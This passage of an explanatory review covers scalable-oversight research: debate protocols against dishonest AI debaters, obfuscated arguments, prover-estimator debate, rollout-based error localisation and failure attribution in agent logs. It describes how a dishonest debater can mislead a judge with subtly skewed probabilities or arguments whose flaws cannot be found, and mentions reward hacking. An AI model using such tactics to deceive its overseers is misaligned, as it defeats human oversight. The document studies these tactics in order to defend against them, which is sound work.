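Barnes and colleagues propose cross-examination as a remedy. Before choosing what to attack, B puts the question to a copy of A from the moment A made the claim. The copy doesn't know what B will attack, so it can't pick the meaning that avoids the objection. If the copy includes 5, B objects to the double counting, and if it excludes 5, B attacks the count of two. If several copies give different answers, B shows the judge the contradiction.

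Copying a language model only requires running it again without the later messages. Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two, in which one partner leaves the room and later answers the same question without seeing the rest of the debate. They had not yet tested this.

Copies also make halving work when the middle state is too large to write out in full. A can then give only a summary, and because the summary may fit many different states, A can choose a different one depending on which half B attacks. With cross-examination, B can ask copies of A about any detail of any state. If the copies answer consistently, A is as committed as if it had written everything down.

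### When people disagree about a step

The protocols above assume that every question put to a person has one definite answer. Irving and colleagues had already noticed that halving fails when the computation involves chance. Suppose A simulates 1,024 tosses of a fair coin and reports 1,024 heads. The whole result is practically impossible, but B can't point to a false step or a false half, because any single toss could have landed heads.

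Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have A state a probability for each step, such as a 75% chance that a person would call a study flawed. To draw the outcome, each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is no higher than A's probability, the answer is yes. Each debater gets the other's number from an independent copy, so neither can adjust its own number to control the outcome.

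At any step, B can stop the debate and challenge A's probability. The referee then asks many people that one question and compares their answers with A's figure. If about three-quarters of them call the study flawed, A wins.

However, A can still cheat by shifting every probability slightly. Suppose a contract passes only if reviewers accept all 1,024 of its clauses.

| | Chance that a reviewer accepts a clause | Chance that all 1,024 pass |
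|---|---|---|
| True figures | 99.9% | 36% |
| A's figures | 99.99% | 90% |

A's figure for each clause is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the referee asked 1,000 people about one clause, on average one would reject it under the true figure and 0.1 under A's, so the answers would often fit both. So B can't win by challenging any single clause, even though A's conclusion is badly wrong.

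Theorem 6.2 deals with this by limiting how sensitive the conclusion can be. The limit is called a Lipschitz condition, and K measures the sensitivity:

```
change in the chance that the conclusion is "yes"
    <  K × largest change in the chance of "yes" at any step
```

For the contract, K is at least 600, because a shift of 0.09 percentage points per clause moves the result by 54 points. If the contract needed only most clauses to pass, and reviewers accepted each clause 80% of the time, K would be about 3. A would then have to misstate the figures by roughly 30 points to change the result, and B could easily expose that.

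The number of questions people must answer grows in proportion to K². Ignoring constant factors, the protocol therefore saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 32 for 1,024 steps. The contract's K is far above this limit. Like random step sampling, the method works only for conclusions that can survive small errors.

The constant factors are also large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million human answers to the disputed question, because the referee must measure the share of "yes" answers very precisely. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version of this theorem in Lean, with different constants.

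### What the theorems assume

Debate requires an argument that a person with enough time could check step by step. It reduces the number of steps that people actually check, but it can't help when an AI system can't write out how it reached its answer in checkable steps.

The honest debater must also predict what people would say about every step. In the theorems, both debaters can consult the black box. But during training, AI systems would have to rely on what they had learned about human judgement, and people would answer only the referee's questions. After training, the debate would run without people, and users would trust A's answer unless B objected.

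Small prediction errors can be a serious problem for B. Suppose B predicts people's answers correctly for 99% of the complaints, including complaint 700. It will still wrongly disagree with A about ten other complaints on average. If B can't tell these disagreements apart from the one over A's real error, it has only about a 9% chance of pointing to complaint 700.

People must also judge the last step correctly. If they consistently misjudge a certain kind of step, a dishonest debater can steer the dispute toward a step of that kind. In slides for a 2024 talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such biases as an open problem.

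Finally, B must be able to find a fault by redoing the computation, and B can't do this if A's argument has a flaw that neither debater can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) extend debate to a broader class of problems, as long as conclusions aren't too sensitive to errors in their supporting claims.

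### Looking for the disputed premise together

Two debaters could also work together to find where they disagree. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared this approach with ordinary debate. They gave expert-level multiple-choice questions to two pairs of language models acting as advisers, and kept 620 cases in which the two advisers disagreed and one was right. Two weaker models acted as judges.

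In the debates, each adviser defended its original answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, the advisers had up to five turns to read each other's reasoning, list every point of conflict and say who had the stronger argument on each. Each could keep its own answer or adopt the other's.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Ordinary debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads separate arguments from both advisers | 57.0% |
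| Collaborative disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the answer of the stronger adviser | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. But ordinary debate was a weak baseline, since picking one of the two advisers' answers at random would have been right 50% of the time. Collaboration also did slightly worse than always trusting the stronger adviser. In a second test, Jiang and colleagues balanced the questions so that each adviser started out right about half the time. Collaboration then averaged about 59% and debate about 42%, which suggests its advantage didn't come only from following the stronger adviser.

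The judges contributed little to the collaborative results, because the advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and the judges almost always accepted what they agreed on, right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are generally honest, whereas the debate theorems allow one side to lie.

The experiment doesn't test halving. The advisers' reasoning had only four to six steps, and they listed all their conflicts at once. No one stated a middle state or chose a half, and no referee decided the case by checking a single step. The debates also didn't follow Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols, so the experiment's poor results are not evidence against the theorems.

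## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

In the debates about primes and complaints, B could always pick the right half because it could redo the computation. But sometimes both debaters know a conclusion is false and neither can tell where the argument for it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* (2020) and reported that they had no fix for it.

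Their account has four premises:

1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
2. Only a few steps are faulty, but they are enough to invalidate the argument.
3. The argument is so long that a simple search is unlikely to find a faulty step.
4. Neither debater knows where the faulty steps are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

The judge can't side with a debater just for saying there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

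| | Obfuscated argument | Long, sound argument |
|---|---|---|
| A says | Every step is valid | Every step is valid |
| B says | There is a flaw, but I can't find it | There is a flaw, but I can't find it |
| The judge checks a step | It is almost always valid | It is always valid |

A debater with a sound argument could still win by convincing the judge that its opponent could find any flaw. Barnes and Christiano worry about cases in which the debater can't do this, for example because its confidence comes from having seen many similar problems.

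### The factoring example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13.

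Suppose A claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it. B knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but not which one.

A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the debaters can limit the dispute to that range. Halving the range until one number is left takes about 1,024 rounds. If B could choose the correct half every time, it would find a factor of RSA-2048. RSA encryption relies on factoring such numbers being impractical.

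Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate. B's argument is a proof that the primality test works, and B might convince the judge that a mistake in that proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. They were more worried about arguments that don't look suspicious.

### What the debates between people showed

Barnes and Christiano found these obfuscated arguments while testing debate on physics questions, including problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had answered at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every question they were studying. They saw no easy way to find the flaws without checking every claim.

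Honest arguments could also be long and fragile. One contained around 30 claims before the researchers had written out half of it. To rule for the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims, each must be about 99.6% certain for the conclusion to be 90% certain.

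They suggest that experts often know an answer for reasons that don't fit into an argument a layperson can follow. An experienced physicist may see at once that an answer is wrong, but this may not help them find the mistake among dozens of small claims.

These debates show that skilled people can construct such arguments, but Barnes and Christiano report no success rates. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

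### Why halving turns into random search

In a debate over 1,024 steps, B has to choose the half that contains the flaw ten times in a row. If B has no idea where the flaw is, each choice has a 50% chance of being correct. Its chance of reaching the faulty step is then 1 in 1,024, the same as if it drew one step at random.

Even a weak clue helps. The table assumes that there is one faulty step and that B's choices are independent.

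| Chance that B chooses the right half | Chance of reaching the faulty step | Average number of debates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 165 |
| 75% | 5.6% | 18 |
| 90% | 35% | 3 |

Barnes and Christiano conclude that, if debaters can't be relied on to find flaws, people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. Debate adds little for small arguments, because the debaters can write them out in full and a model trained to imitate a human checker can read every step.

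*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same loss in formal terms. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that people can't judge, and each step can be expanded into 1,000 smaller ones that people can judge. If B knows which of the original steps is wrong, A needs to expand only that one, and the debate covers 2,000 steps instead of a million. If one is wrong but neither debater knows which, B has to check all the expansions, which total a million steps.

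The post suggests letting B give A a related problem that B has built around a secret solution. In the factoring debate, B could multiply two primes it has chosen and ask A which half of the range contains a factor. If A can't answer, its failure to find a factor of RSA-2048 means little. According to the post, this approach works for some problems but not others.

### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

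*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* offers the main reply to the problem. B no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be right:

1. A answers the question, and B estimates the probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. A splits the claim into parts.
3. B gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts, which also gives a probability for each part.
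4. A picks one part and says whether B's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
5. They repeat this with the chosen part until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

A gains points if B's probability is wrong in the direction A named and loses points if it is wrong in the other direction. At each level, the rules also compare B's probability for the claim with what B's probabilities for the parts imply.

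Suppose A claims that a company's total spending figure is right because the figures for all ten departments are right. Both debaters know that the total is wrong, but can't explain to the judge how they know. Exactly one department's figure is wrong, and neither debater knows which.

In an ordinary debate, B would have to name the wrong department and would be right one time in ten. Here, B says that exactly one of the ten departments is wrong, with all equally likely, so B gives the total a 0% chance of being right and each department's figure a 90% chance. These estimates are consistent, so A gains nothing from comparing them. A then picks the sales department, and the judge checks its receipts.

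| Result of the check | Probability | A's points if it said 90% was too low | A's points if it said 90% was too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sales figure is right | 90% | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| The sales figure is wrong | 10% | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

A can't expect to gain from either answer. It also misses a small reward that it would have earned at the start by admitting that the total was wrong. That reward depends on how well A's original answer agrees with B's estimate.

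But if A secretly knew the sales figure was right, it could pick sales, say 90% was too low and gain 0.1 points every time. B therefore has to know roughly what A knows. Brown-Cohen and Irving posted a summary of the protocol, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), and Irving confirmed in the comments that the protocol needs this condition. He expects the condition to hold if the debaters are similar models and B can see A's context or reasoning, but not if A is much stronger.

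### The theorem and its stability condition

The protocol also requires honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. The number ρ (rho) measures how large the effect can be:

```
if each part's answer changes with probability at most ε,
the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε
```

Suppose 40 of 60 studies support a drug, and we conclude that most of the studies support it. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to change that conclusion. If those ten are chosen at random, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being among them, so ρ is 1/0.25, or 4. If 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one wrong study is enough to change the conclusion, so ρ is 50. A proof that needs all of its 1,024 steps also fails if one step is wrong, so its ρ is 1,024.

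The main theorem compares what A can earn by being honest with what it can earn otherwise:

```
d = number of levels at which A splits a claim
c = share of questions that A answers correctly
η = a margin that B can reduce by doing more computation

honest A with stable arguments:
    average reward is at least  1 / ρ^(d+1)

any A, against a suitable B:
    average reward is at most   c / ρ^(d+1) + η
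```

The first guarantee also requires that A can answer every part correctly. If η is small, an A that gets half the questions wrong can earn only about half as much as an honest A, so training should favor honesty.

B needs more computing power than A, and the amount multiplies by eight for each extra part in a split. For ten parts, that factor alone is about a billion, so A can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the original theorem, caused by how the paper had defined stability.

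Without stability, a dishonest B could defeat an honest A. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 1,000 parts, all correct. B falsely claims that exactly one is wrong, so it gives the conclusion a 0% chance and each part a 99.9% chance. B is completely wrong about the conclusion, but only 0.1 percentage points off on any part. With ρ = 4 and one level of splitting, A gains 0.001 points for exposing that error, instead of the 0.0625 it would have earned from an honest B.

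The protocol therefore rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This makes it less useful, but doesn't let dishonest arguments through.

It also means that, even with the protocol, bisection is no better than random search. When A halves a derivation in which every step matters, both halves have to be right, so ρ is 2 at each level. Over ten levels, the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows to about 2^10, or 1,024.

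### How much of the problem remains

In a comment on the 2025 summary, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments threaten methods that split claims recursively. In her view, the problem had always been how to distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both is hard to fool but doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had given. She also noted that the stability condition excludes proofs that need every step to be correct.

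Irving agreed with her assessment. He and Brown-Cohen had already written that their result did not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. They do prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, because a majority vote can then be right even if some of the pieces are wrong. But the judge has to know that the pieces are independent, unlike, for example, ten news stories that repeat one press release.

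Barnes saw two ways the problem could still be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Second, someone might design a protocol for detecting when the debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in it. Such a protocol would let people trust some long, fragile arguments that prover-estimator debate rejects.

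The 2026 paper suggests that debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

### Random search with better weights

In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced B's probability estimates with random sampling. A splits its claim into parts as before. B can win at once by showing that the split is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, B draws one part at random, and the debate continues on that part.

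B should sometimes pick some claims more often than others. Suppose a conclusion needs one key measurement to be right and a majority of 99 studies to support it, and A says that 66 do. B should pick the measurement about 20% of the time and one of the 66 studies at random the other 80%. If the conclusion is false, B then has at least a 20% chance of picking a false claim, whether the fault is in the measurement or the studies. If B picked uniformly from all 67 claims, it would find a false measurement only 1.5% of the time.

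Over d levels, B's chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 parts at each of three levels and a ρ of 4, that chance is at least 1 in 64, even though the full argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom level. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. B needs to understand only how the conclusion depends on the parts, not which parts are true.

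Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask questions and the bottom-level questions are all different. Finding the flaw then takes on the order of ρ^d questions. This makes precise Barnes and Christiano's conclusion that an argument has to be small or robust. They leave open whether B could do better by using its ability to solve the same problems as A.

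### Experiments with trained models

Irving wrote in 2025 that the experiments since Barnes and Christiano's had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried training language models with prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. The models had one to eight billion parameters, and more capable models judged the final claims.

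The training largely failed. In the main experiment, B's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and A barely changed from its starting model. In a sample debate after training, A's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and B gave nearly all of the subclaims a probability close to 50%.

Guan and Hou blame their results on a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. Their experiment can't separate the effect of this mismatch from those of small models, shallow debates and unreliable judgements, all of which they list as limitations. They say the results do not refute the theory. They did not test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

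Debate training has worked better elsewhere. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training models on mathematics tasks with known answers. When a judge scored a single model's answers, the scores kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, both scores and accuracy rose. This is encouraging for debate as a training method, but a rise in overall accuracy doesn't show whether B can handle an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

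## Bisection by completing partial solutions

A checker who knows the right final answer can test a partial solution without judging any of its steps. The checker has a language model finish the first half of a wrong solution several times and counts how many of these completions, or rollouts, reach the right answer. The first half is probably sound if some do, and probably contains the fault if none do. The model doesn't have to locate the flaw, unlike a debater facing an obfuscated argument.

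### OmegaPRM

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced this search in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, as part of a system called OmegaPRM. They wanted to train process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Training these models takes many labelled steps, and human labelling is expensive. Earlier automatic methods ran rollouts after every step, whereas OmegaPRM bisects an incorrect solution. At each cut, a model completes the prefix k times, and the prefix counts as good if any completion reaches the right answer.

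The paper's example finds an error at step 7 after three cuts. The cuts fit a solution with eight steps.

| Cut after step | Successful rollouts | Verdict | Steps still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | good | 5–8 |
| 6 | 50% | good | 7–8 |
| 7 | 0% | bad | 7 |

For a solution with M steps, testing every step takes O(kM) rollouts and halving takes O(k log M), where k is the number of rollouts per test. Luo and colleagues used k = 8 and cut each solution into about 16 pieces, so halving takes about 32 rollouts and testing every piece takes up to 128. The pieces are of roughly equal length, so the one the search finds may not be a complete inference.

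Counting rollouts understates the work for long solutions, because each rollout has to write out the rest of the solution. To find a fault at step 700 of 1,024 by bisection, the model would write about 27,700 steps if its completions were as long as the parts of the original they replace. Testing every prefix up to step 700 would take about 3.8 million. Reading the whole solution once covers only 1,024 steps, so rollouts are worth using only if the checker can't judge the steps reliably by reading them.

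OmegaPRM also keeps its rollouts. A rollout that ends in a wrong answer is another faulty solution, which the system can bisect too. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues produced 15 million labelled examples, compared with 200,000 when they tested every step. This 75-fold gain comes from both bisecting and reusing rollouts, so it doesn't show how much bisection saves by itself.

### Recoverable prefixes and correct prefixes

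Rollouts measure whether a model can reach the right answer from a prefix, not whether the prefix is correct. A model given a prefix containing "7 × 8 = 54" may correct it to 56 and continue. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows a model reaching the right answer from a prefix with an obvious error at step 6. A model may also fail from a correct prefix because the rest of the problem is too hard for it.

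OmegaPRM accepts a prefix if even one rollout succeeds. With eight rollouts, both kinds of mistake are common:

```
flawed prefix that the model repairs in 5% of rollouts:
    chance of passing  =  1 − 0.95^8  =  34%

sound prefix that the model completes in 20% of rollouts:
    chance of failing  =  0.8^8       =  17%
```

The search reports a step after the faulty one if a flawed prefix passes, and a step before it if a sound prefix fails.

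Suppose a solution has 16 pieces and the fault is in piece 11. The search tests the prefixes ending at pieces 8, 12, 10 and 11. Those ending at 8 and 10 are sound, and the other two are flawed. The table shows how often the search would find piece 11 under different rules for passing a prefix, using the same 20% and 5% success rates.

| A prefix passes if | Sound prefix passes | Flawed prefix fails | All four verdicts are right |
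|---|---|---|---|
| any of 8 rollouts succeeds | 83% | 66% | 30% |
| any of 32 rollouts succeeds | 99.9% | 19% | 4% |
| more than half of 8 rollouts succeed | 1% | over 99.9% | about 0.01% |
| at least 4 of 32 rollouts succeed | 91% | 93% | 71% |

Under OmegaPRM's rule, more rollouts make the search worse because they give the model more chances to repair a flawed prefix. Extra rollouts help only if the cut-off lies between the success rates for sound and flawed prefixes, which are not known in advance.

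In this example, exactly one success in eight rollouts barely distinguishes a sound prefix from a flawed one, since sound prefixes produce that result 34% of the time and flawed ones 28%. Consistent with this, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that labels are least reliable for prefixes that pass with few successes. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) recommends training on the count itself, such as one success in eight, because another eight rollouts could give a different fraction. Luo and colleagues had already found that their reward model classified more steps correctly after training on fractions (70.1%) than after training on yes-or-no labels (63.3%).

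Later systems changed the cut-off. *ReARTeR* (2025), which trains models that look up documents as they reason, borrows OmegaPRM's halving search but labels a step correct only if more than half of the rollouts succeed. Sun and colleagues compare each prefix with the bare problem. A prefix passes if the model's estimated success rate from there is more than half its success rate from the start. If the model solves the bare problem 20% of the time, the cut-off is 10%, which means at least four successes in 32 rollouts, as in the last row of the table. (Their estimate also weights each rollout by how probable the model found its text.)

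This adjusts for hard problems, but a flawed prefix that the model usually repairs will still pass. Noisy binary search doesn't fix this, because the same prefix would usually pass again each time the search retested it.

### What a stronger model changes

With a stronger model, fewer sound prefixes fail, but more flawed ones pass because the model repairs them. Suppose a better model raises the success rate in the example from 20% to 50% on sound prefixes and from 5% to 20% on flawed ones. With eight rollouts, a sound prefix then fails 0.4% of the time, but a flawed one passes 83% of the time.

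*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real solutions. On questions that a model rarely solved, its rollouts tended to place the first error too early. Of the two models compared most closely, the stronger one placed errors too late mainly on questions it usually solved, and these late locations were often close to the true one.

The best model for completing partial solutions is therefore one that sometimes fails. Luo and colleagues ran 32 rollouts on each question before searching and dropped the question if all succeeded or all failed. They say this reduces both kinds of error but can't eliminate them.

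### How well rollouts agree with people

Ding and colleagues tested rollouts on the 3,400 expert-marked solutions in ProcessBench, with eight rollouts per step. They counted a label as noise if the rollouts and the experts disagreed about where the first error was, or whether there was one. The noise ratio was 56.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 51.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A method that relies mainly on questions the model can usually solve reduced these figures to 19.1% and 29.4%.

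Ding and colleagues got these figures by testing the steps in order, rather than by halving, and stopping at the first step from which no rollout succeeds. They chose this method partly because OmegaPRM's kind of tree search is hard to run in parallel. But testing in order gives sound prefixes more chances to fail. In the 16-piece example, all ten sound prefixes would have to pass before the test reached piece 11, so the chance of reporting that piece is 11%, compared with 30% for halving. Halving might therefore agree with the experts more often, though Ding and colleagues didn't test this.

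*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared rollout labels for individual steps with human labels from the PRM800K dataset, using seven Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The rollout labels matched the human labels 61% to 66.5% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter model did worse than the smallest models, which specialize in mathematics.

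They then had another language model read the successful rollouts. A rollout no longer counted as a success for a step if it reached the right answer by explicitly correcting that step. With the better of two judging models in each case, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%. This removes some false passes, but a sound prefix still fails the test if the model generating the rollouts doesn't complete it correctly.

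Labels this noisy can still be useful for training. In Luo and colleagues' tests, Gemini Pro solved 69.4% of a set of competition problems when its votes were weighted by a reward model trained on OmegaPRM's labels, and 67.6% when the reward model was trained on PRM800K's human labels. Errors in individual labels matter less when a model learns from 1.5 million labels, but that averaging doesn't help someone find the fault in one particular solution.

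### Spending rollouts where they help

A fixed number of rollouts wastes compute on easy problems and may be too small for hard ones. Sun and colleagues keep the halving search but adjust it to each problem. They start with 16 rollouts from the bare problem and add more, up to 72, until at least ten have succeeded. In 22,000 wrong solutions, errors tended to come early in hard problems and late in easy ones, so they also move the first cut away from the midpoint by a quarter of the solution's length, earlier for hard problems and later for easy ones.

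They compared three searches on the same 800 wrong solutions. The first two used 48 rollouts per test.

| Search | Prefixes tested | Rollouts | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Halving | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| Adaptive halving | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

Bisection reduced the number of tests by only 38%, because the solutions averaged ten steps. Moving the first split point saved another 81 tests. Most of the further savings came from running fewer rollouts per test.

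Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, adjust the number of rollouts for each prefix. They begin with six rollouts and sort them into three groups by length and by how confident the model was. They then add rollouts to the group whose success rate is most uncertain, and stop when the estimate is precise enough or the total reaches 32. Their system uses these estimates to explore a tree of partial solutions rather than to bisect a single wrong solution. More precise estimates reduce the effect of chance, but the success rate still measures recoverability.

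### Asking the model to name the step

By 2026, several groups had replaced the search with a direct question to the model. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a model its own wrong solution and a correct reference solution, usually written by a person. The model compares them, names the first wrong step, writes a replacement and continues from there. Finding the error this way requires no bisection or rollouts.

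They tested this on 334 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, with 32 new rollouts for each.

| Where the rollouts start | Successful rollouts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| Just before the named step | 0.073% | 31 |
| Just after the named step | 0.071% | 29 |
| After the replacement step | 1.56% | 80 |
| After a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |

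The second and third rows show that rollout tests fail on very hard problems. The success rate is almost the same before and after the supposed error, and more than 99% of eight-rollout tests would contain no successful rollout. A halving search would then reject nearly every prefix and identify step 1 as the faulty step. But when Yang and colleagues used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to locate the first errors in wrong solutions, more than 60% came after step 50.

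The higher success rate after a replacement doesn't prove that the model named the right step, because the model had seen the reference solution and its replacement may have contained a useful hint. Yang and colleagues discarded replacements that gave away the final answer, but the result was much weaker without the reference, which suggests that the reference contributed a lot.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, use no reference solution. The model identifies the first wrong step in its failed attempt and generates four new continuations from just before that step. It is then trained to favor the continuations that succeed. A second version restarts at a random step instead. Neither version uses bisection. Restarting at a random step worked about as well as standard training. On programming problems, restarting at the identified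 step reached the same pass rates as standard training with a third to a half as much training.

The model often named the wrong step. Claude Opus 4.5 marked the first error in the failed programs, and about half of the restarts came after that error, so their continuations built on the mistake. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of restarts from clean prefixes and 16.3% of restarts from flawed ones. A rollout test with k = 4 would therefore have rejected 71% of the clean prefixes and accepted 16% of the flawed ones. The success rate is some evidence of correctness, but a few rollouts are a weak test of any one prefix.

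Restarting too late is worse than restarting too early, because a model that doesn't go back far enough keeps the error, while going back too far only means redoing some sound steps. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) analyze this difference mathematically in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*. For example, suppose a problem has 20 steps, with two options at each and only one right sequence. A model that guesses has about a one in a million chance of solving it. If the model learns its first wrong step after each failure, it can switch to the other option there and needs at most 21 attempts.

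Wolf and colleagues prove that the number of attempts stays manageable even if the model finds the first wrong step only some of the time. But if it keeps choosing steps in the second half until all of them are ruled out, its chance of getting the first step right doesn't improve for about 2^10, or 1,024, attempts in this example. Rollouts from a strong model tend to lead the search to a step that is too late, which is the slower kind of error, because the model repairs early mistakes.

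## Bisection compared with other searches of agent logs

Rollouts test a partial solution by running a model many times. Most studies of failed AI agents use a method that takes less compute: they give a language model the log of the failed run and ask where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways for the model to search the log: halving it, reading it all at once, and reading it step by step.

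### The Who&When study

The Who&When dataset contains 184 annotated failures of multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles take turns working on a task. An algorithm assembled the systems behind 126 of the failures, and those logs have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 failures come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and their logs have 5 to 130 steps.

The annotators looked for the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake such that correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. The decisive error can come after the first faulty step. For example, an agent may misspell a search term at step 4, the first faulty step, recover, and then make the decisive error at step 9 by opening the wrong year's report.

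The annotation guide didn't quite match this definition. Annotators were supposed to first choose the agent with the most serious mistake and then one of that agent's steps, so they could pass over an earlier decisive error by another agent.

Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or nearly half an hour per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

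The main tests used GPT-4o. In the halving method, the model read the log and predicted which half contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step was left. The table shows how often each method picked the labelled step, with and without the model being given the right answer to the original task.

| Method | Generated systems, with answer | Generated systems, without | Hand-built system, with answer | Hand-built system, without |
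|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

Zhang and colleagues rank step-by-step reading first, halving second and whole-log reading last. But on the hand-built system, each method was right on only two to five of 58 logs, so one or two lucky answers could change the order.

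Bisection didn't reduce the amount of reading either. These are the average amounts read on the hand-built system, with accuracy averaged over the tests with and without the answer.

| Method | Tokens per log | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17,106 | 4.4% |
| Halving | 34,659 | 6.9% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 7.9% |
| Hybrid | 149,177 | 12.3% |

In bisection, the model reads the whole log, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on, so it reads about twice as much text as it would in a single pass. In the hybrid method, the model reads the whole log to name the responsible agent and then checks only that agent's steps one by one. The hybrid method was the most accurate but required the most reading.

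All three basic methods did worse on longer logs, and their accuracy was close to zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps. Reading the whole log came within five steps of the label 43% of the time, compared with 36% for halving and 34% for step-by-step reading.

### What the comparison did not test

*StepFinder* (2026) describes the random baseline as drawing one step from the log and reporting it as the faulty one without checking it, so the baseline is not random step sampling. Ten reliable checks on randomly chosen steps of a 50-step log would find a single faulty step 20% of the time, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

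The 19.1% baseline also looks too high. The generated logs average about nine steps, so a uniform guess would be right only about 12% of the time. By that standard, all three methods did slightly better than chance, even without the answer.

The halving method asked the model which half of the log was more likely to contain the error. Bisection as described so far would instead test whether the files, notes and results after step 25 were still sound, but an agent's log often doesn't record enough to tell. Because the halving method never tests a state, bisection's guarantee of ending at a faulty step doesn't apply. Once the model has chosen the later half, it also can't see the earlier steps that might explain what it is reading.

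By a rough calculation, the answers were right only about 62% of the time. A 50-step log needs five or six halvings, and a final score of 6.9% implies that rate if each answer has the same chance of being right, independently of the others.

The prompt may have contributed to this. Zhang and colleagues told the model to output only "upper half" or "lower half" when halving, but asked it for reasons in the other two methods. When they removed the request for reasons from the step-by-step prompt, that method's accuracy on the generated systems fell by 4.4 percentage points. They did not test halving with a request for reasons, and they left halving out of their tests of the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1.

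### How the scores have changed

The GPT-4o scores are now mostly outdated, though progress was uneven at first. In late 2025, *DoVer* (2025) reported only about 20% accuracy on Who&When, even with GPT-5 and a better prompt for reading the whole log. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five methods including halving found the right step in 30.4% to 36.4% of all 184 logs, according to *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

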